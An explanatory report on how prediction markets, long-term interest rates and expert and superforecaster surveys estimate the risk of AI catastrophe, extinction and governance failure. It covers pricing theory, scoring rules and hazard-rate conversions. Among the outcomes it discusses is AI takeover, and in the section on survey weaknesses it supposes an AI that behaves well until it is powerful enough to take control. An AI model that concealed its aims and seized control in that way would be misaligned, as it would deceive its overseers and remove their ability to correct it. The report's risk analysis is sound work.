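# Whether markets and forecasting platforms price the risk of AI catastrophe and governance failure, compared with expert views

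## How a probability is read from a price, a forecast or a survey

Estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster, or how likely governments are to restrict it, come from several sources. Researchers poll experts. Websites combine their users' forecasts into a single probability. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the prices of ordinary bonds and shares move with what investors expect of the coming decades. Each source yields a probability, or something an analyst can turn into one. These probabilities usually measure different quantities, although commentators often compare them directly. They refer to different events and dates, and some are derived from prices while others are stated opinions.

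### The harms and their thresholds

Two of the definitions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on a survey the institute ran in May and June 2026. The survey defines an AI catastrophe as an event in which AI directly causes the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. With about 8 billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which this report calls a major AI harm event.

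Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out altogether, but the wording varies between sources. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus concerns AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which a few thousand people could survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. Its organisers used the term "existential catastrophe", which covered extinction and also a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that killed billions but left a sizeable population under the machines' control could fall outside that definition.

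Differing definitions of "catastrophe" are the biggest obstacle to comparing these probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reported on 272 experts who rated AI risks over three rounds. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a "catastrophic outcome" in that study meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", within five years. The death threshold is about 800 times lower than the one for an AI catastrophe, and the financial threshold is nearly the same as the one for a major AI harm event. Two panels with identical beliefs about the future could therefore report very different probabilities of "catastrophe" if they defined it differently.

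Some estimates are also conditional. Saeri's experts judged what would happen if companies and organisations stayed on their current course, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. A reader can't work out an overall probability from such answers without knowing how likely the respondent thinks each condition is. For example, someone who gives 1% under slow progress and 9% under rapid progress, and who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, holds an overall probability of 3%.

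Governance risk is a looser notion. It can mean the chance that governments or companies restrict, pause or newly regulate AI, or the chance that their oversight of it fails. Strict rules and failed oversight are nearly opposite outcomes, so a figure for "governance risk" means little unless the event is named. The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a question ends as yes or no, also strongly affect what the figure measures. For example, the 2026 survey included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models of the AI company Anthropic. Most people would call that a restriction, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

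### Who answers, and what they gain by being right

Trading by pension funds, banks, insurers and households sets the prices of large companies' shares and US government bonds, including inflation-linked bonds (TIPS). These investors trade for many reasons besides AI, and they lose money if they misjudge what an asset will be worth. They don't state a probability, so an analyst has to infer one from prices using a model, and if the model is wrong the probability will be too.

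An event contract is more direct, since it pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event occurs by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. People trade these contracts on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, which use real money, and Manifold, which uses play money. Analysts usually take the midpoint between what buyers offer and what sellers ask as the implied probability. According to the magazine Asterisk (2026), sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. AI accounts for dozens of markets with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which laboratory will have the top model on a certain date. A market with high volume may still have only a few traders, each wagering thousands of dollars.

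Users of a forecasting platform such as Metaculus enter probabilities rather than trade. They can revise their entries at any time, and the site combines them. Users mostly gain a score and a public record, though some tournaments also offer prize money.

Survey researchers choose whom to ask. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the standing panel behind the 2026 survey. The panel then had 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations, along with 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusual accuracy. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were short-range, and it is unclear whether the skill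 carries over to events decades away. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, whatever they answer. The usual summary is the median, the figure with half the answers above it and half below, which a few extreme replies can't move far.

On top of the fee, Murphy and colleagues offer prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules. These are formulas under which a forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. The best known, the Brier score, charges a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is q therefore expects a penalty of

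q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest exactly at p = q. Shading the answer in either direction costs her something on average. Much earlier survey work on AI paid for participation alone, so a careless answer earned as much as a careful one.

### The pricing rule

A price needs more translation than a survey answer does. The starting point is a general rule of finance theory, which Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use to interpret bond yields:

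price = E[M × payoff]

E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future. It is higher in futures where people are poorer, because an extra dollar then meets a more pressing need. A common textbook version is M = β(c₁/c₀)^(−γ), where c₀ is consumption today, c₁ is consumption in that future, β measures patience, and γ measures how much people dislike risk.

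The price of an event contract that pays $1 if the event happens is the probability of the event, P, times a weight, the average value of M in the futures where the event happens. A safe bond that pays $1 on the same date costs the average of M over all futures. Traders see only the contract's price, not the probability and the weight separately.

Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 in five years if some AI-driven disaster has happened. The probability P implied by that price depends on interest rates and on how much an extra dollar would be worth to traders after the disaster. If money elsewhere earns 4% a year, a certain dollar in five years is worth 82 cents today. If the disaster would leave traders no richer or poorer than otherwise, 10 cents equals P × 0.82, and P is about 12%. If it would make them poorer, so that a dollar would be worth one and a half times the average to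 them, 10 cents equals P × 1.5 × 0.82, and P is about 8%. If the event came with a boom, and a dollar were worth half the average, P would be about 24%.

The delay before a contract pays out pushes its price below the probability. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) argues that this effect can be larger in prediction markets than the interest rate suggests, because traders also want compensation for money they cannot use until the contract settles. The other adjustment is the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for an asset that does badly when they are worst off. A contract that pays in a disaster does well when they are worst off, so its risk premium is negative. Buyers accept an expected loss, as they do with fire insurance, and this pushes the price above the probability.

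None of this would matter for a bet on something unconnected with anyone's fortunes. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) gives the example of a bet on whether the number of sunspots over some period is odd or even. The outcome doesn't affect anyone's wealth, so M is the same on both sides and only the delay separates price from probability. An AI disaster, by contrast, would greatly affect people's fortunes. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists trading fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, thin order books and stale quotes among the other things that can separate a contract's price from a pure belief. A fee of a cent or two hardly affects a contract at 50 cents, but it can equal or exceed the value of one whose true probability is 1%.

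### When nobody is left to collect

If humanity dies out, nobody is there to consume anything, and M in that future is zero. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the textbook rule normally requires M to be positive in every possible future, because otherwise an investor could pick up a possible payoff for free. Extinction is one of the rare cases where the requirement fails. (Another, oddly, is a world of such abundance that nobody wants an extra dollar.)

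A contract that pays only on extinction has a price of P × 0, because no one would be left to spend the payout. The price is zero whether the probability P is 1% or 90%, so a zero price is not evidence that traders think extinction is unlikely.

Betting on survival has the same problem. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives to 2050 pays in every future where a dollar has any value, so its price is the same as that of a safe bond maturing in 2050. If investors grow more afraid of extinction, both prices fall and their ratio stays at one. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that the price ratio of any two claims that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about futures in which M is above zero. Extinction risk can still change the overall level of prices for future payments, so economists look for it in long-term interest rates.

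A payout becomes useless only when no one is left to receive it. People buy life insurance, for example, to provide for their heirs. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) likewise distinguishes an individual's mortality, which reproduction at least partly offsets, from extinction, which removes the heirs along with the investor.

If people survive a catastrophe but are left poorer, an extra dollar is worth more to them, which pushes the price of a contract on the event above its probability. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a burst of AI progress that enriches the owners of AI firms and cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. (Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper.) With Chen's value of 4 for risk aversion, a dollar in that future is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2 times as much as if consumption had stayed level. Ignoring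 the delay before payout, a contract that pays $1 if such an event happens would sell for about 3 cents if the true probability were 1%.

In the formula behind that figure, M grows without limit as consumption falls toward zero, so anyone who models extinction as zero consumption could conclude that a payout after extinction is infinitely valuable. Chen notes in the preface, the part a human wrote, that the AI agents had been careless on this point, and that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined.

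So the weight on a probability doesn't rise steadily with the size of the harm, and it drops to zero at extinction. A major AI harm event costing $100 billion, less than a thousandth of a year's world output, barely changes M. An AI catastrophe that kills one person in ten and impoverishes the rest could raise M several times over, provided the exchange and the currency still function well enough for the contract to pay.

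Forecasters competing for accuracy prizes face a version of the same problem. If nobody can levy the penalty after extinction, only the second term of the Brier formula remains, (1 − q)p², and the best answer is p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' judgments, since these are available at once. This gives people a reason to think hard, but a group that shares a mistake will still score well. A flat survey fee at least gives people no motive to lower their answers toward zero.

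### Turning a cumulative probability into a yearly rate

Differences in dates are easier to repair than differences in thresholds. The tool is the hazard rate, the probability per year that an event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without the event is e^(−hT), so the cumulative probability is P = 1 − e^(−hT). Solving for h gives

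h = −ln(1 − P)/T

Converting probabilities to constant annual hazard rates makes forecasts over different periods comparable. A 5% chance of a disaster within five years is a hazard rate of −ln(0.95)/5, or 1.03% a year. That is more than three times the rate implied by a 20% chance within 74 years, roughly the rest of the century, which is −ln(0.80)/74, or 0.30% a year, even though 20% is the larger total probability.

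The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) did a similar calculation for pandemics that kill more than a million people, but converted an annual probability into a ten-year one. It counted four in the past hundred years, which gives 4% a year, and 1 − 0.96¹⁰ gives 33.5% over a decade. The formula converts 33.5% back to 4.1% a year instead of 4% because it compounds continuously, while Samotsvety's calculation compounds once a year.

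When a panel answers one question with one date, converting its median probability to a hazard rate gives the panel's median hazard rate, because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order. The same is not true of the average.

The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant, which suits pandemics better than a technology that changes every few months. Forecasts from the same source for two dates can show whether the rate changes. If a forecaster gives 2% within five years and 6% within 25, the rate is 0.40% a year for the first five years and ln(0.98/0.94)/20, or about 0.21% a year, for the next twenty. A single rate for the whole period, 0.25% a year, would hide that she expects the annual risk to roughly halve after the first five years.

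## What experts and superforecasters say: the 2026 panel and other surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is probably the most useful current survey to compare with markets. The institute asks specialists, superforecasters and the public the same precisely defined questions, and repeats some of them over time. Wave 9 of LEAP ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

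The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no head count, but an earlier round suggests the panel's usual size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. "The median expert" on this panel therefore usually studies AI or its effects rather than building it. The experts don't seem to have answered carelessly, since Murphy and colleagues report that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

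### Harm events and catastrophes in Wave 9

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. The threshold is 50 deaths, which a single airliner crash can cause, so a high probability over 24 years isn't surprising.

Experts and superforecasters also agreed that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability by 2031 of about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

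The institute asked panelists to forecast an AI catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity, both overall and under different scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' overall medians. The superforecasters' overall medians come from *Bloomberg*, a piece on the Greek news site Insider.gr that retells a Bloomberg article about the survey.

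| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' figure is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists attributed the difference to governments and the public having less time to adapt when progress is fast. They disagreed about what would happen after a smaller disaster. Some expected it to serve as an early warning and lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

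Converted to hazard rates, the experts' overall medians come to about 0.07% a year up to 2030, 0.09% a year from then to 2050, and 0.06% a year for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' medians come to roughly 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.03% for the same periods. The median panelist in each group spreads the danger fairly evenly over 75 years, whereas some writers on AI risk expect a short, dangerous period followed by safety.

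The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, including war and pandemics. The median expert put the probability at 10% by 2100, or 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute then divided each respondent's AI figure by their total. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Respondents with high shares argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster. If they are right, AI catastrophes will be hard to distinguish from other kinds, and two people who expect the same events could give different numbers for AI.

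Several Wave 9 questions concern governance and smaller losses. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The panel also gave even odds that a major government will restrict an AI release by 2030. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The corresponding forecasts for 2026 are $25 billion and $31 billion, so at least part of the survey can soon be checked.

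### The 2022 tournament and reciprocal scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about the same scale of catastrophe four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The median specialist put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%.

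Experts and superforecasters came closest on nuclear war and differed most on AI. AI specialists gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, against 2.13% for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the specialists gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that they disagreed partly about how fragile the world is, since views about AI alone wouldn't affect a forecast of nuclear war.

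Most of the forecasters will not live long enough to see their forecasts for 2100 scored, so the organisers tried reciprocal scoring, the method that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed. Each participant gave her own probability and predicted what other participants would answer. A participant who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but expected the superforecasters' median to be 2% would do well if their median was close to 2%, regardless of her own estimate. The reasoning is that someone who can predict how other informed people will weigh the evidence probably understands the evidence too. The organisers paid bonuses to participants who both predicted others well and wrote persuasive explanations.

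Participants who were best at predicting the others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Some readers may take this as a point in favour of the low estimates, but I would be wary of the inference, for a simple reason:

 people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is near the middle of the group can score well with little effort, while someone at 40% in a group centred on 2% has to imagine a very different outlook. The method partly rewards having typical views, and in this tournament the typical views were low.

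Debate didn't bring the groups closer to agreement either. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although the tournament offered money for persuading others. Participants who discussed the tournament afterwards partly blamed its format. One recalled that replies to his notes took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that other people had written their own notes in a hurry.

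The institute's 2025 report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the tournament's short-range forecasts with what had happened. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, while the specialists had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

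This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over specialists on AI, but it doesn't show that the specialists' 12% was right. The participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators while disagreeing about extinction. If both groups expect the same developments over the next few years, we can't use those developments to judge which group is right about the rest of the century.

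### Whether the two groups have converged

Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose only slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%, while the experts' median fell from 12% to 5%. The experts' median was more than five times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026.

Most of that narrowing could come from a change in who counts as an expert. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about human extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. LEAP draws on a wider range of economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. The fall from 12% to 5% therefore doesn't show that individual experts became less worried.

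The superforecasters' estimates are better for comparison over time because "superforecaster" meant much the same thing in both years. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% in 2022. In 2026 it was 0.1%, ten times as high, although little more than half as much time was left. They seem to expect some of the risk to come sooner, without having raised their estimate for the whole century by much.

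Experts and superforecasters now broadly agree on the pace of AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, from April and May 2026. It includes forecasts of AI's importance in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

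Both groups also gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at a limited cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These views differ from the older pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers Wave 4, the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, but where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

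The remaining disagreement is mainly about how far a disaster would spread. Superforecasters give a slightly higher probability than experts that AI will cause serious harm, but they think that harm is less than half as likely to reach a tenth of humanity. Every AI catastrophe would also count as a major AI harm event, so dividing the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of a major harm event gives a rough chance that a catastrophe occurs if a major harm event does. For 2050, the experts' medians give 2% divided by 62%, or about 3%, and the superforecasters' give 0.88% divided by 70%, or about 1.3%.

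Superforecasters expect a harm event, but most are still optimistic about AI. In Wave 8, 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The public also gave the lowest odds of a major harm event.

People who expected fast progress again did better in more recent scoring. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a small example from Wave 8, the median expert and superforecaster predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take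 a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had already reached three hours and six minutes.

People who worry about AI don't appear to be poor forecasters of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed predictions from a group, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. The forecasting group Samotsvety also has a strong record, and 13 of its forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

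Even a forecaster who predicted every AI test score correctly could misjudge the consequences of AI progress, such as whether governments would react to a first disaster or whether an AI system would try to harm people at all. The forecasting record so far gives a reason to discount the superforecasters' very low figures for the near term, but it helps much less in choosing between 2% and 5% for the century.

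### Surveys with higher figures

Other surveys have produced much higher estimates. The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for people who work on extinction risk and AI safety. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

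Selection explains much of this. People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it, and the organisers of such a meeting don't invite them. One commenter on the results said that the guests came largely from one school of thought within AI safety, and that the organisers had recommended essays by its leading members beforehand. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that the meeting drew people who were already concerned.

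The wording also matters, because disempowerment could mean that machines run the world while billions of people live on, which wouldn't count as a catastrophe in LEAP. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said need not be bad. Someone with those views could consistently answer 30% at the summit and 3% on LEAP.

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much broader population, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked different respondents different versions of a question about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% among those asked about future AI advances in general and 10% among those asked about a human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead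 to that outcome, so its probability can't exceed the general one. The higher figure probably arose because the wording brought a vivid story to mind.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports on a December 2024 survey of researchers with an even wider spread. A quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes that an outsider can't defer to the experts here because they don't agree with one another.

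The most alarming headline came from a Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues at MIT published in June 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts came from 37 countries and rated the risks anonymously in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts see one another's reasoning between rounds and can revise their answers. Anonymity limits the pressure to follow senior colleagues, but the method can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

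The study conflicts with LEAP less than it appears to, because it also counted losses above $100 billion and civilisation-scale harm to things such as privacy and democracy. Its catastrophes are closer to LEAP's major AI harm event, which LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031, than to LEAP's AI catastrophe, which they gave a 0.3% chance by 2030. A respondent who expects one enormous cyberattack and no mass deaths could give a high probability for both the study's catastrophe and LEAP's major harm event.

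A difference remains after that adjustment. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still well above LEAP's 16%. Some of the excess comes from including harms to privacy and democracy, since LEAP counts only deaths and monetary losses. The long list may also raise the total, because people tend to assign more total probability when they consider possibilities one at a time.

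The MIT team also published averages, while LEAP publishes medians. A few very worried respondents can raise an average above 10% even when most of the panel answers far below that. For example, if nine people answer 2% and one answers 90%, the average is 10.8% and the median is 2%.

The table puts the main results on a common yearly scale, using the hazard-rate formula and assuming a constant rate.

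| Respondents | Event | Answer | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2.4% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 5% by 2100 | 0.07% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 12% by 2100 | 0.16% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% by 2100 | 0.4% |
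| MIT Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or intangible harm | At least 10% by 2030, for each of 18 risks | 2% per risk |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 4% |

The highest yearly rate is more than a hundred times the lowest, and the largest jump comes from lowering the threshold for harm. Among the answers about mass death, extinction or loss of control, the highest rate is about 12 times the lowest, and the most worried group is also the most self-selected.

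Deliberate selection can produce an even wider gap. For its earlier project with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so neither the threshold nor the wording can explain the difference.

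### Weaknesses of the surveys, and the replies

These figures have an obvious weakness as a standard for judging markets, because forecasters have little incentive to be accurate about distant events. LEAP's accuracy prizes can reward a good forecast of cybercrime in 2026, but no one can pay out on a catastrophe in 2100 within the forecaster's career. An expert who wants to draw attention to AI risk, or to calm people down, can therefore overstate or understate that risk without penalty.

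The usual response to this problem is to score forecasts whose outcomes can be observed. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the standard remedy for vague predictions, setting a deadline and waiting, doesn't work for human extinction. But smaller losses of money or life can be observed, and he thinks we may learn something from them about the larger risks. This approach works if large disasters are scaled-up versions of small ones, but it would fail if the worst outcomes had a different kind of cause, such as an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control.

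Refusals and dropouts can also skew the results. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that specialists willing to spend months on such an odd project would be unusually open to odd ideas, such as AI ending humanity. If so, the remaining experts' median estimate of that risk was too high. LEAP pays participants and uses shorter monthly surveys, which should reduce the effect, though people with no interest in AI's future are still unlikely to join.

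In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. People answering on a scale from 0 to 100 may treat 1% as the lowest reasonable answer. An institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among experts, who had mostly formed a view already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities.

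That is plausible, but as another commenter pointed out, an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the answer a thousandfold. In the public experiment, people who answered in odds seem to have also seen examples of very unlikely events, so their low answers may owe as much to the examples as to the format. The superforecasters' 0.88% in Wave 9 does at least suggest that some panelists think in fractions of a percent.

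LEAP has also misreported one of its own results. In its first surveys, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute's report presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability that progress would be rapid. The blogger titotal described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and that everyone would recognise it, could answer 30%, because that is the average share she expects, or 0%, because the most likely outcome is that nobody chooses it.

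The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report in November 2025. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) record the new wording, which says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that progress has been rapid. The mistake doesn't undermine the Wave 9 catastrophe figures, since those forecasts take the scenario as given. It does matter for combining the slow and rapid forecasts, which requires the probability of each scenario. As a rough limit, someone who accepted the experts' slow, rapid and overall medians for 2030, and thought moderate progress at least as dangerous as slow progress, could give rapid progress a probability of no more than about 24%.

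Other critics think it is a mistake to estimate these probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government needs some basis for a probability before acting on it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike partly from physics. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past events and no comparable theory of how an advanced AI would behave. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which in their critics' view gains undeserved authority when expressed as a number.

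They object only to forecasts of existential risk. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. An AI catastrophe as LEAP defines it is less extreme than extinction but still far outside anything in the historical record, so much of their argument applies to it too. The best reply is that governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing such events, and even a decision to spend nothing implicitly assumes a probability. This justifies asking for estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate.

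Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues similarly in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions vary so widely because nobody has any idea, and so they reveal little about the world. Differences in threshold and wording explain some of the spread, but not all of it. In the 2022 tournament, where everyone answered the same question, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

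The Forecasting Research Institute has recently added forecasts by AI models, which can be rerun whenever the news changes. In September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are well above the human experts'. The institute defends the approach by noting that one model had matched superforecasters on its general forecasting test in July. But the test uses questions that resolve fairly soon, so good results on it, like the human forecasters' record, may not carry over to distant catastrophes. The models were also trained on text that contains many of the experts' estimates, which makes them a poor independent check.

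The surveys therefore support only coarse comparisons with market prices. A price implying a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe would put the risk at more than ten times the median of either LEAP group. A price implying 0.03% or 0.07% would match one group or the other, but the forecasters' records so far are not precise enough to show which figure is more accurate.

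## What long-term interest rates say about AI growth and extinction

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses real interest rates on long-term government bonds to gauge what investors expect from AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, because the extra money would matter little to them, or if they expect to be dead, because they could not spend it. If either belief spread among investors, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract money. Long-term real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring rapid growth or extinction.

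The paper defines "transformative AI" as technology that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It considers only two outcomes: aligned AI that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI that drives humanity extinct. This excludes an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and a machine takeover that leaves people alive.

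### The interest-rate equation

The textbook formula for the real interest rate, with a separate term for extinction, is

r = δ + h + γg − ½γ(γ+1)σ²

Here r is the real interest rate per year, and δ is impatience, the rate at which people discount future enjoyment just because it lies in the future. The hazard rate of extinction is h, and the expected growth of consumption per person is g. As in the pricing rule for M, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The variance of growth, σ², measures how unsure people are about their future consumption.

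The formula follows from the pricing rule, under which a safe bond that pays one unit of consumption in a year costs E[M]. M is zero if humanity has died out. If it has survived, which has probability e^(−h), M is e^(−δ)(c₁/c₀)^(−γ). The bond's price is therefore

e^(−r) = e^(−δ) × e^(−h) × E[(c₁/c₀)^(−γ)]

When the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve, the last factor equals e^(−γg + ½γ(γ+1)σ²), and collecting the exponents gives the equation. Chow and colleagues write the final term as ½γ²σ² because they define g as the average growth of the logarithm of consumption. Both versions give the same rate.

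A 1% yearly chance of human extinction adds one percentage point to the interest rate, however people feel about risk. The effect of growth depends on γ. With γ at 1, impatience at 1% and no uncertainty, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The final term has a minus sign because people who don't know how much they will have tend to save in case they end up with little. Economists call this precautionary saving, and several of the objections to this approach are based on it.

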